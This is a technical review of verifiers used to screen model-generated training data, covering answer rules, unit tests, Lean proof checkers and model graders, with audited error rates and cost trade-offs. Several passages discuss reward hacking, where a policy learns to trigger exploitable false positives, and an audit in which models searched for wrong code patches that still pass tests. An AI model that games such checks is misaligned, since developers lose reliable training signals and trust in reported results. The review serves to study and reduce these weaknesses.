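# Cost and coverage trade-offs among verifiers for generated training data

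## What a verifier is, and how its cost, coverage and errors are measured

Developers of large language models increasingly train them on *generated data*, which includes solutions, programs, proofs and dialogues written by a model. Generated data is plentiful, but some of it is wrong. A model trained on wrong solutions learns to produce more of them, and its quality can decay if the cycle repeats over several generations, which researchers call model collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes the usual precaution of having a machine or a person screen new examples before retraining and discarding those that fail. A *verifier* is any such screening procedure. It takes a task and a generated output and returns a verdict or a score.

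Developers use a verifier's verdicts either to filter data before training or to reward the model during reinforcement learning. In *filtering*, the developer trains on only the outputs that the verifier accepts. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes several answers to each prompt, the verifier scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the score is a verifier's verdict on correctness rather than a learned estimate of what people prefer. Developers can inspect a filtered dataset for the verifier's mistakes before training begins, but mistakes in a reward change what the policy writes next.

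### Kinds of verifier

The cheapest verifier is an *answer rule*, a program that compares a final answer with a reference answer. Such a rule may treat equivalent answers as different if they are written differently; *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *Unit tests* run a generated program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A *proof checker*, such as the one built into the language Lean, confirms mechanically that a formal proof establishes its formal statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, points out that this does not confirm that the statement captures the intended problem.

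A *model grader* is a language model that judges outputs, with or without a reference answer. The reference makes a large difference. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that grading without one is as hard as finding the first mistake in a response. A *process reward model* scores the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. For open-ended work, such as medical advice or an essay, developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a model grader or a person applies.

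*Human experts* can judge nearly anything, but they are slow. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) note that human verdicts can apply to any task and most closely reflect its purpose. For that reason, developers often use human verdicts to train cheaper verifiers.

To measure how often a verifier errs, researchers compare its verdicts with those of an *oracle*, which they treat as true. The oracle is often a human judgement or an exact check, and it can also be wrong. The number of errors counted depends on the choice of oracle. For example, accepting a lucky guess that follows bad reasoning is right if the goal is a correct final answer but, as Gupta and Joshi observe, a mistake if the goal is valid reasoning.

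### Cost

The *fixed cost* of a verifier is the cost of creating it, whether by writing an answer key, test suite, formal statement or rubric, or by training a grader. The *marginal cost* is the cost of one more verdict. With fixed cost F, marginal cost m and n verdicts, the average cost per verdict is F/n + m. Reinforcement learning samples each task many times, so F/n becomes small and m makes up most of the average. When a filter checks only one or two outputs per task, most of the cost is F.

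Developers can often get a low m by accepting a high F. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, describes this as front-loading. An answer key makes a hard-to-check competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does the same for a coding problem. Once the key or the tests exist, each verdict costs almost nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, contrasts such verdicts with a model grader's, which require the developer to serve a second model and pay to run it for every reward.

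Setting up a verifier can take considerable up-front work. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns changes to public code repositories into checkable tasks. For each change, it separates the fix from its tests, restores the repository to its state before the fix, packages everything in a container, and confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Some tests still checked behaviour that the task description never mentioned, or had a typo as the expected output. The team therefore built a model grader to judge the tasks and their tests, which added to the up-front work.

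Besides cost, Wan and colleagues consider how early a verifier gives its verdict and how often one can ask for it, since a robot may break something before a final check could run.

### Two kinds of coverage

*Task coverage* is the share of tasks on which a verifier can return a meaningful verdict. In a collection of exam questions, Su and colleagues found that 60.3% of the mathematics problems had single-term numerical answers that a rule could check, compared with 45.4% of problems across many subjects. These figures depend heavily on where the tasks come from. Reference answers in their mathematics test set averaged between 34 and 54 words, while those in the popular datasets GSM8K and MATH averaged one word or slightly more. Rules appear able to check nearly all mathematics answers partly because researchers have favoured datasets that suit such rules.

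*Test coverage* is the share of an output's possible faults that a given check would expose. It is easily confused with task coverage. If every program in a dataset has a test suite, task coverage is complete, but the suites may test so little that they miss most faults.

Nobody can list all the faults a program might have, so engineers use proxies to measure test coverage. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of its decision outcomes that they exercise, such as both sides of an "if". For a mutation score, engineers deliberately add small faults to the program and count how many the tests detect.

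All of these measures can mislead, because a test can run a faulty line without flagging the wrong result. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, say that a test *triggers* a fault when the faulty program behaves differently from a correct one, and *detects* it when the test's own expected value also flags the difference. On faults in model-written code, model-written suites with near-maximal coverage triggered around a third and detected 1 to 2%. The researchers kept only the hardest fault for each task, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary bugs. The more important result is the gap between triggering and detecting, which came mostly from wrong expected values, which coverage does not measure.

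Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, reached a related result with over 100,000 model-written tests for Java projects. Coverage was informative when the code the model was given to write tests from was already correct. When that code might contain the bug, coverage did not reliably indicate whether the tests would find it. The same uncertainty about the code exists when a model writes tests from generated code.

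### Error rates, and why the base rate matters

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs the verifier accepts. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of correct outputs it rejects. *Recall* is the share of correct outputs it accepts, which equals 1 minus FNR. *Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

*Youden's J* is recall minus FPR, which is how much more likely a correct output is to pass than a wrong one. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts everything has a recall and an FPR of 1, so its J is 0, the same as a coin toss. A negative J means that wrong outputs are more likely to pass than correct ones.

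Recall and FPR look at correct and wrong outputs separately. Precision depends also on the *base rate*, the share of outputs that were correct before anyone checked:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

Suppose a verifier with 90% recall and a 5% FPR judges 10,000 outputs. Its J is 0.85 regardless of how many of the outputs are correct. The table shows its results on an easy set of tasks, where the generator is right 20% of the time, and a hard set, where the generator is right 2% of the time.

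| | 20% correct | 2% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct and accepted | 1,800 | 180 |
| Wrong outputs | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrong and accepted | 400 | 490 |
| Precision | 82% | 27% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Outputs generated per correct one kept | 5.6 | 55.6 |

On the hard tasks, nearly three-quarters of the accepted data is wrong, though the verifier is no worse than before. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, has gone up slightly, but a verifier that rejected everything would have 98% accuracy on these tasks. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision on the hard tasks only to 29%. Getting precision back to 82% would require reducing the FPR from 5% to about 0.4%.

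The verifier can still be useful on hard tasks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called verifier gain, which is precision minus the generator's own accuracy. Here the gain is 62 points on the easy set and 25 on the hard one, so filtering improves both. The hard set improves more in relative terms, from 2% correct to 27%, but verifier gain doesn't measure whether 27% is good enough to train on.

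The FPR itself can change with the generator. In tests of 37 models, Lu and colleagues found that stronger models used as verifiers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models of the same family. An error rate therefore describes how a verifier performs on the outputs used to measure it.

Error rates also don't show whether errors follow a pattern. An error is *random* if, given whether the output is correct, it does not depend on the task or the output. It is *systematic* if it depends on some property of either, such as the format of the answer. A policy can learn to cause some systematic errors but not random ones, and a wrong acceptance that it can learn to trigger is an *exploitable false positive*. Exploiting one is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better.

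### From verdict to training signal

How a verdict acts on the policy depends on the algorithm. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each reward with the others. The result is the answer's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

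Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, and the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each rejected answer gets about −0.58. These values use the population standard deviation, which divides by the group size, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by the group size minus one gives +1.62 and −0.54.

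The formula uses only the verifier's verdicts. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it receives the same +1.73 as the correct one, and a correct answer that the verifier rejects receives −0.58, like every other rejected answer. If the verifier accepts all eight answers or none, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all answers get the same verdict. When the verifier accepts one answer in eight, that answer gets +2.65. Lone acceptances are typical of hard prompts, where correct answers are rare and an acceptance is therefore least trustworthy, so the largest rewards can go to the answers whose verdicts are most doubtful.

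### The verifier's law, and the reply to it

Wei has made the strongest general claim about why all this matters. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions for a task to be easy to verify:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
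- a verdict takes a few seconds;
- many verdicts can run at once;
- the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely, with little noise;
- the check can rank solutions by degree.

His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved most of them. But he notes that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would have trouble becoming popular. This weakens the inference, because popular benchmarks then contain few tasks that are hard to check and cannot show how well training works on such tasks.

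The law builds on an older intuition that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Sudoku is the standard example. Wei lists exceptions, such as fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than writing it, and testing a diet, which would take years even though anyone can propose one in a sentence.

Outside the class of problems called NP, checking can be harder than generating. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Much of the intuition that checking is easier comes from the study of NP, which is defined by having solutions that are easy to check.

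A checker can avoid having to decide whether arbitrary programs halt by requiring a proof of halting with each program and rejecting any it cannot follow. This is sensible, and training pipelines do something similar when they discard outputs they cannot check. Doing so raises the false negative rate (FNR), because some discarded outputs are correct, and lowers task coverage, because some tasks have no solutions in an easily checked form.

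John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that if he researched the objects in his house deeply, he would expect most to prove bad in ways he had never thought to look for. This is only an illustration, but the same problem applies to anyone who writes tests or a rubric, because a check covers only the faults its author thought of. A commenter on the essay adds that specifying what you want in a formal verification language can take as much work as writing the code.

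The Qwen Team goes further and says that coding agents now produce complex solutions easily, and that checking them reliably has become the harder problem. The claim is about checking whether code does what the user wanted, while running a test suite still takes few resources.

Distinguishing between running a check and writing one removes much of the disagreement. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) explicitly separates judging whether a given answer meets a specification from generating a full list of acceptable answers. Models that generate such lists leave out correct answers, which the resulting verifier then wrongly rejects.

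The evidence mostly favours the usual view that judging a solution is easier than producing one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to open-ended frontier mathematics problems, and each judged a consistently higher share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get the same score for judging as for writing, because it would agree with the human annotators on exactly the steps it had got right. A higher judging score therefore shows that the verdicts carry some information, but not that they are accurate or take little compute. The gain from using a verifier also varies by subject. Lu and colleagues found it consistently higher on mathematical and logical tasks than on the others they tried, which included commonsense and factual questions.

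## Audits of answer rules, unit tests and proof checkers

### How an audit works

An audit measures a verifier's errors without training a model. The auditor runs the verifier on a fixed set of outputs and counts its disagreements with an oracle. Most of the effort goes into getting the oracle's verdicts. Some auditors ask people or a strong model to judge each output. Others run a longer test suite, compare a program's behaviour with that of a known fix, or construct outputs whose correctness is known in advance.

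Audits also measure different error rates. One may report the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects, while another reports the share of rejected outputs that are correct. These rates can differ several-fold for the same verifier.

An audit cannot show what happens once a policy trains against the verifier, because the audited outputs come from a model that the verifier has never rewarded. A wrong acceptance that is rare in the audit can become common during training. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits understate exploitable false positives for this reason, but they say nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

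### Answer rules

An answer rule works in three steps. *Extraction* finds the final answer in the response, often by looking for a box that the prompt asked the model to use. *Normalisation* puts the answer into a standard form, for example by removing spaces and formatting commands. *Equivalence testing* compares the result with the reference, either as strings, as numbers within a tolerance, or as expressions in a computer algebra system. A correct answer can fail at any step. It may have no box, keep a stray full stop after normalisation, or contain words that the algebra system cannot parse.

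*From Accuracy to Robustness* audits three widely used answer rules. The researchers collected two model-written answers to each of 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, 8,000 answers in all, and had GPT-4o label each one by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people separately labelled 1,000 examples, including some from general science. Their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

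The rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, with precision of about 99% or higher on mathematics and at least 98% on general science. Recall was lower and varied much more. The table gives recall on answers from one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Rule | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
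| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The study's headline figure is an average recall of 86%, which matches the Verl rule's average over the four mathematics datasets. Verl mostly compares strings. The other two rules can interpret LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use to write mathematics, and they average 92% and 93%. Better-programmed rules therefore accept about half of the correct mathematics answers that Verl rejects, but better programming helps less in science, where even the best rule rejects 42% of correct answers.

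Some of the rejected answers are plainly equivalent to the reference. In one case, the reference was the binomial coefficient "n choose 4" and the model wrote it as a fraction. In another, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°. These are the same angle, but a rule that does not use the question as input cannot determine that the answer is an angle.

Recall also fell as the generator improved. The Hugging Face rule's recall averaged 92% on answers from two reasoning models and was higher on answers from weaker models. The researchers attribute this to strong models solving harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms. If so, a rule rejects a larger share of correct answers on the problems that developers most want to collect.

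Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied rejected answers. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed a rule called Prime Verifier. Two language models then compared each response with the reference answer. Both marked 87,000 of them (38.5%) as correct. The researchers read 200 of these and found one mistake. That check gives little information about how many correct answers the two models missed, so the true count may be higher.

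The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The FNR is the share of correct answers that were rejected. There were about a million responses, so the rule accepted at most about 774,000. If all of those were correct, the rule rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, an FNR of about 10%, which is close to what the other audit found for mathematics. The FNR would be higher if many responses had no boxed answer.

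Natural language caused the most wrong rejections, for example when the reference or the response included words as well as symbols. Formatting came second, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality, came third. The rate of wrong rejections varied by source. In CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

Both of these audits depend on a model's labels. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or a final full stop, so any rejection of a rewrite is an error. She tested four configurations of common rules and scored each only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle.

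| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got any verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade: string, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite that it could process, but it crashed on or failed to parse some, including every rewrite in set notation. These failures are gaps in task coverage, whereas the two Math-Verify configurations returned wrong verdicts. If a pipeline gives both cases a reward of zero, the developer cannot tell whether to fix the parser or the comparison.

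The last two rows come from the same library with different settings, and their verdicts differed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Benchmark scores and training rewards can therefore depend on a setting that papers seldom report.

These acceptance rates do not estimate recall on real answers, because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. Math-Verify is the Hugging Face rule that averaged 93% recall on mathematics in the earlier audit. The acceptance rates also depend on the reference answers, 2,000 of which Xin made up to test rare forms. Without these, the string normaliser's acceptance falls from 95.2% to 87.8%, just below the cascade's 88.3%.

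Xin concludes that the main problem is careless handling of text, since whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration. That share is so high partly because the audit contained 15,704 whitespace and punctuation rewrites and only 634 rewritten sets. The configuration rejected the two kinds at similar rates, 37.2% and 37.5% respectively. The finding that a trailing full stop can make a correct answer lose its reward still stands, and this problem is easy to fix. The natural-language mismatches that Xu and colleagues found are harder to fix with rules.

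The audit also found that the cascade accepts one kind of wrong answer. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. The average acceptance rate over all sizes, 16.0%, does not show this threshold.

### Unit tests

A test suite can err in the opposite direction by accepting a wrong program that behaves correctly on the chosen inputs. If the suite's expected values are right, it accepts every correct program. Adding valid tests can lower the false positive rate but cannot raise it. However, no finite suite covers every input of a typical program.

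Suppose a wrong program fails on 1% of inputs and the tests are a random sample. The chance that n tests all miss the fault is 0.99 to the power n, which is 97% for three tests, 35% for 105 and 0.05% for 764. Real tests are not random samples, so the chance can be lower if an engineer deliberately chose awkward inputs, or higher if the tests may repeat the same easy case.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised the average number of tests per task in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python tasks, from 9.6 to 764. They showed ChatGPT the reference solution for each task and had it propose about 30 inputs, which a program then altered to produce about a thousand more. They got the expected outputs by running a reference solution on each input.

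Under the new tests, the share of tasks that models appeared to solve fell by as much as 19.3% with one attempt per task and 28.9% with a hundred. The original tests had accepted one program that was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order, but the order happened to come out right on the original test inputs.

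If the expanded tests are the oracle, these results also show that the original tests' error rates depended on the generator. GPT-4 passed the original tests on 145 tasks and the expanded ones on 125. StarCoder, a much weaker model, passed them on 56 and 48. The original tests' precision was therefore 86% for both models, but they accepted 20 of GPT-4's 39 wrong programs (an FPR of 51%) and only 8 of StarCoder's 116 (7%). A strong model's wrong programs are more often nearly right, and those are the ones a short suite misses. Both models are old, but the same effect should apply to their successors.

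Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. A subset averaging 16 tests per task, selected partly by keeping tests that had caught wrong programs from other models, gave GPT-4 a pass rate of 78.0%, close to the 76.2% under the full set. A subset of about 11 tests chosen only to preserve branch coverage gave 86.0%, barely below the original 88.4%. Choosing tests for the mistakes that models make therefore caught far more wrong programs than choosing them for coverage, and required only about five more tests per task.

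Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did a similar audit of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks that developers use for both training and evaluation. MBPP has about three tests per task, while an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from a small coding model. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones. On about two-thirds of the tasks for which Zhang could measure a failure rate, no accepted program failed. On the rest, a wrong program that passes the weak tests will pass them every time, so these errors are systematic and do not average out.

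The extended tests are also fallible. Zhang later examined all 2,821 cases from training runs in which a program had passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. The program was actually wrong in only 47.6% of them, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. In the others, the extended tests had rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, required an unstated convention or run into a time or memory limit. The share of wrong programs was 68.8% under his first classification rules, and it fell as he found more defects in the tests. An audit that assumes the extended tests are correct can therefore considerably overstate the original tests' errors.

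### Tests for changes to whole repositories

In SWE-bench Verified, each task is a real issue from an open-source Python project. A model submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and the issue counts as resolved if the patch passes the project's tests. R2E-Gym offers similar tasks for training. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked in how many such tasks a model could, by searching, find a wrong patch that passes the tests. Rajan counted a passing patch as wrong only if it behaved differently from the reference fix when both were run on the same inputs.

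Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix in 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs when it was shown part of the reference fix, and in an average of 32.0% when it was not. In R2E-Gym, the tests accepted a wrong patch in 2 to 4 of 16 tasks. A patch that behaves differently from the reference is not always wrong, because an issue may have several valid fixes. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the 22.4% to 8.2% and the 57.8% to 21.8%.

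Comparing passing patches with the reference lowered the audit's result from 28.6% in the first version to 22.4%, because on three of the tasks the only passing "wrong" patches were the reference fix.

These figures are shares of tasks on which a determined search succeeds, so they rise with the searcher's skill and are not false positive rates on ordinary outputs. To study ordinary outputs, Rajan examined patches that developers had already accepted as training data because they passed the tests. From one public set, he took 873 patches that did not match the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the issue described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. A second reviewer's verdicts gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. The same method gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym's training data, and a stricter version gave 2.3% for a third set. No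 person labelled any of these cases. The model calls that wrote the comparison scripts for the first set cost $45.88, or about five cents per patch.

Human-written repository tests can also be too strict. A test taken from a project's history may check details of the original fix that are not in the issue. In an audit cited by Rajan, OpenAI found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions. The audit covered only hard tasks, so this figure does not describe the whole benchmark.

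### When a model writes the tests

The argument that tests err towards acceptance holds only if their expected values are right. A model that writes a test without running a correct program has to predict the expected value. If it predicts wrongly, the test rejects every correct program. Hamidi and colleagues found that wrong expected values are common in model-written test suites.

Adding tests increases the chance that a suite rejects correct code. If each test has an independent 2% chance of making this error, a suite of three tests is free of such errors 94% of the time, a suite of 20 tests 67%, and a suite of 100 only 13%. A developer who asks a model for more tests to reduce wrong acceptances may end up with a suite that accepts almost nothing.

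Rajan had a model write tests to close the gaps he had found. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the reference fix. The causes he examined were simple mistakes, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. He also cites the SWEPatchTest benchmark, in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

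If a correct program exists, the developer can run each new test on it and discard the tests that it fails. This gate removes most wrong rejections but does not remove tests that are too weak. Rajan's gated runs included 42 tests that a model judge had said would catch a particular wrong patch and that could be checked by execution. When run, 16 of them let the patch through. The gate also requires a trusted solution, which a developer generating new tasks may not have.

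Trusted solutions can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. In one solution, a missing pair of brackets made a date checker reject 31 December 1999. If the researchers had computed expected values from that solution, the new tests would have penalised programs that handled the date correctly. They first rewrote and tested all the reference solutions, which added to the fixed cost.

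### Proof checkers

Lean's *kernel* is the part of the system that checks each step of a formal proof. It does not rely on sample inputs, so it cannot miss an error the way unit tests can when nobody thought to test a particular case.

The kernel's guarantee still covers only the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces the steps from a problem in ordinary language to a reported score. Someone translates the problem into Lean, a model writes a proof, the kernel checks it, and other software records the result. The kernel cannot check whether the original problem was sound, whether the translation kept its meaning, or whether the other software recorded the result correctly. The recording step has failed in practice. A bug in older versions of Lean, since fixed, let some proofs appear successful without the kernel's normal check,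 and at least three published model-written proofs depended on it.

Translation is the larger problem, and it can make a task easier or make it impossible. If a problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, the formal version may include only the inequality. If the assumptions contradict one another, every conclusion follows from them and the proof is trivial. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. Under these conventions, a formula that is true in ordinary mathematics can become false and therefore impossible to prove.

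Automatic checks on five benchmarks in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems including duplicates, produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, for example that a statement divides by a quantity that the checker could not show to be non-zero. In 398 findings, the tools proved a defect, such as by finding a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Just over half of the 398 came from ProverBench, mostly because its files declared axioms, which a prover can cite without proving anything. The other benchmarks had about two proven defects per hundred problems. These counts leave out most mismatches of meaning, which no automatic check can settle.

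To see how defects affect scores, the researchers corrected 20 problems with proven defects and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. By contrast, pass rates fell on the repaired version of ProofNet, a benchmark in which many translations had been too weak. A benchmark can contain both kinds of defect, and its overall score may look reasonable because their effects partly cancel.

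Language models can help find bad translations, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using such a model to select what a person should read. This brings a human expert back into a process valued for its automatic checking.

For generated data, the translation usually has to be automatic too. JURY-RL, a training method that has no reference answers, takes a model's most frequent answer, translates the claim that it is correct into Lean, and accepts the answer if a prover finds a proof. Gupta and Joshi report that its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong despite having a formal proof. Simple answer rules exceed 98% precision, but they need a reference answer. The 84.5% figure would probably differ on harder problems, where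 the base rate of correct answers is lower.

### What decides the direction of error

Gupta and Joshi find that whether a verifier rejects too much or accepts too much depends less on its type than on what it checks and who wrote it. This qualifies the common view that rules reject too much and tests accept too much.

The direction of a verifier's errors depends on whether passing the check is sufficient for correctness or only necessary. Matching a correct reference answer is sufficient, but a correct answer can be written in other ways, so matching rules err by rejecting correct answers. Passing a valid test is only necessary, so tests err by accepting wrong programs. An answer rule that checks only a necessary condition can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule but checks only whether the output labels the given examples correctly,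 so it accepts outputs that list the labels and state no rule. A formal proof is sufficient for its formal statement, so the direction of error depends on whether translating the problem into that statement made it weaker or stronger.

It matters who wrote the reference answer, expected value or formal statement, because each of these arguments assumes that it is right. If a person or model gets it wrong, the usual direction of error can reverse. The fix also depends on the direction. A developer can reduce wrong rejections by sending only the rejected outputs to a second verifier, but catching wrong acceptances requires checking the accepted ones.

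## Audits of model graders and human judges

When a rule rejects an answer, developers usually check it next with a language model. The model can match "sodium chloride" to "NaCl" without a rule written for that purpose, and it can grade essays, which nobody knows how to write a rule for. However, most model graders accept more wrong answers than an answer rule does, and their error rates vary widely with the grader and the answers it grades.

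### How a model grader reaches a verdict

In *reference comparison*, the grader receives the question, a reference answer and the response, and decides whether the two answers agree. Some developers give it the whole response, and others only the extracted final answer. Someone still has to supply the reference, but the method can handle answers that can be worded in many ways, such as chemical names, quantities in different units, or species named in Latin or English.

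In *rubric grading*, the grader gives a verdict on each criterion and a program adds up the points. This suits tasks with many good answers, such as replying to a patient's question. The rubric replaces the reference answer, and its quality limits how useful the verdicts can be.

A process reward model scores a solution step by step. It can catch bad reasoning that leads to a correct final answer, and it can grade a written proof, which has no final answer to compare. But a long solution gives it many chances to err. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, a developer who discards any solution with a flagged step will discard 33% of correct 20-step solutions.

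A *generative* grader writes text, often a chain of reasoning, before its verdict, while a *discriminative* grader outputs the verdict directly. A generative grader can therefore work through steps such as a unit conversion first, but it generates far more tokens.

A grader can replace running a program. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models to identify correct code by reading it, which would let developers use programming tasks that have no tests or need software that is hard to install. They put the time for each verdict at about 300 milliseconds, compared with less than one millisecond for an exact-match rule.

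### Grading against a reference answer

Besides auditing answer rules, *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested model graders on the answers that the Hugging Face rule had not accepted. Random guessing had a precision of 17% on these answers, so only about one in six was correct.

The table gives averages over four mathematics datasets. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers paired 471 problems with bogus answers, many of which had no content. That column shows the highest acceptance rate among six kinds of bogus answer.

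| Grader | Precision | Recall | Bogus answers accepted, worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% | 54% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 51% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79% | 59% | 42.9% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, trained to verify | 73% | 62% | 35.0% |
| xVerify-3B, trained to verify, discriminative | 90% | 78% | 1.1% |
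| general-verifier (1.5B), trained to verify | 90% | 86% | 28.5% |

Training a model to verify answers helped more than making it larger. The 1.5-billion-parameter general-verifier recovered 86% of the correct answers that the rule had missed, while 7-billion-parameter models without this training recovered 51% to 59%. With a base rate of 17%, the general-verifier's precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 2% on ordinary wrong answers, compared with 5% or 6% for the two 1.5-billion-parameter models without this training.

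A small model grader can be useful when run after a rule-based verifier. Adding one raised overall recall by only about three points, because the rule already accepted most correct answers, and kept precision above 98%. Small graders used alone sometimes had lower recall than the combination because they reasoned excessively about simple cases.

A model grader did much worse in another test. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH dataset. The grader had an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2%, while an answer rule had 0% and 10.4%. Replacing the rule with this grader would have made both kinds of error more common and lowered Youden's J from 0.90 to 0.50.

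The earlier audit also included MATH problems, on which the implied FPRs were a few per cent, so the problems alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The grader, its instructions and the model that wrote the answers can all change the rate, so a developer cannot safely rely on a figure from someone else's audit.

Some graders err mainly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi found that AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones. Its J of 0.59 is close to that of the grader on MATH-500, but that grader erred mainly by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi made the wrong answers in their test artificially, so a real generator's mistakes might be harder to catch.

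The GPT-4o labels in the first audit and these artificial mistakes both save human effort, whereas *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used expert labels. The experts labelled QwQ-32B's answers to 3,989 university-level and competition questions in four sciences, and 45% of the answers were correct. In one setting, where graders saw only the final answer and could write at most eight tokens, the best specialised grader, xVerify-9B-C, was right on 96.5% of chemistry answers, 91.8% of physics answers and 89.2% of biology answers.

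Its overall accuracy was 89.1%. As the four subjects have about 1,000 questions each, this implies an accuracy of roughly 79% in mathematics, where answer rules work best. A grader that rejected everything would have scored 55%. Specialised graders tended to reject correct answers in unusual forms, while general models accepted more varied answers but risked accepting more wrong ones. The eight-token limit penalises models that reason first, because they run out of tokens before giving a verdict.

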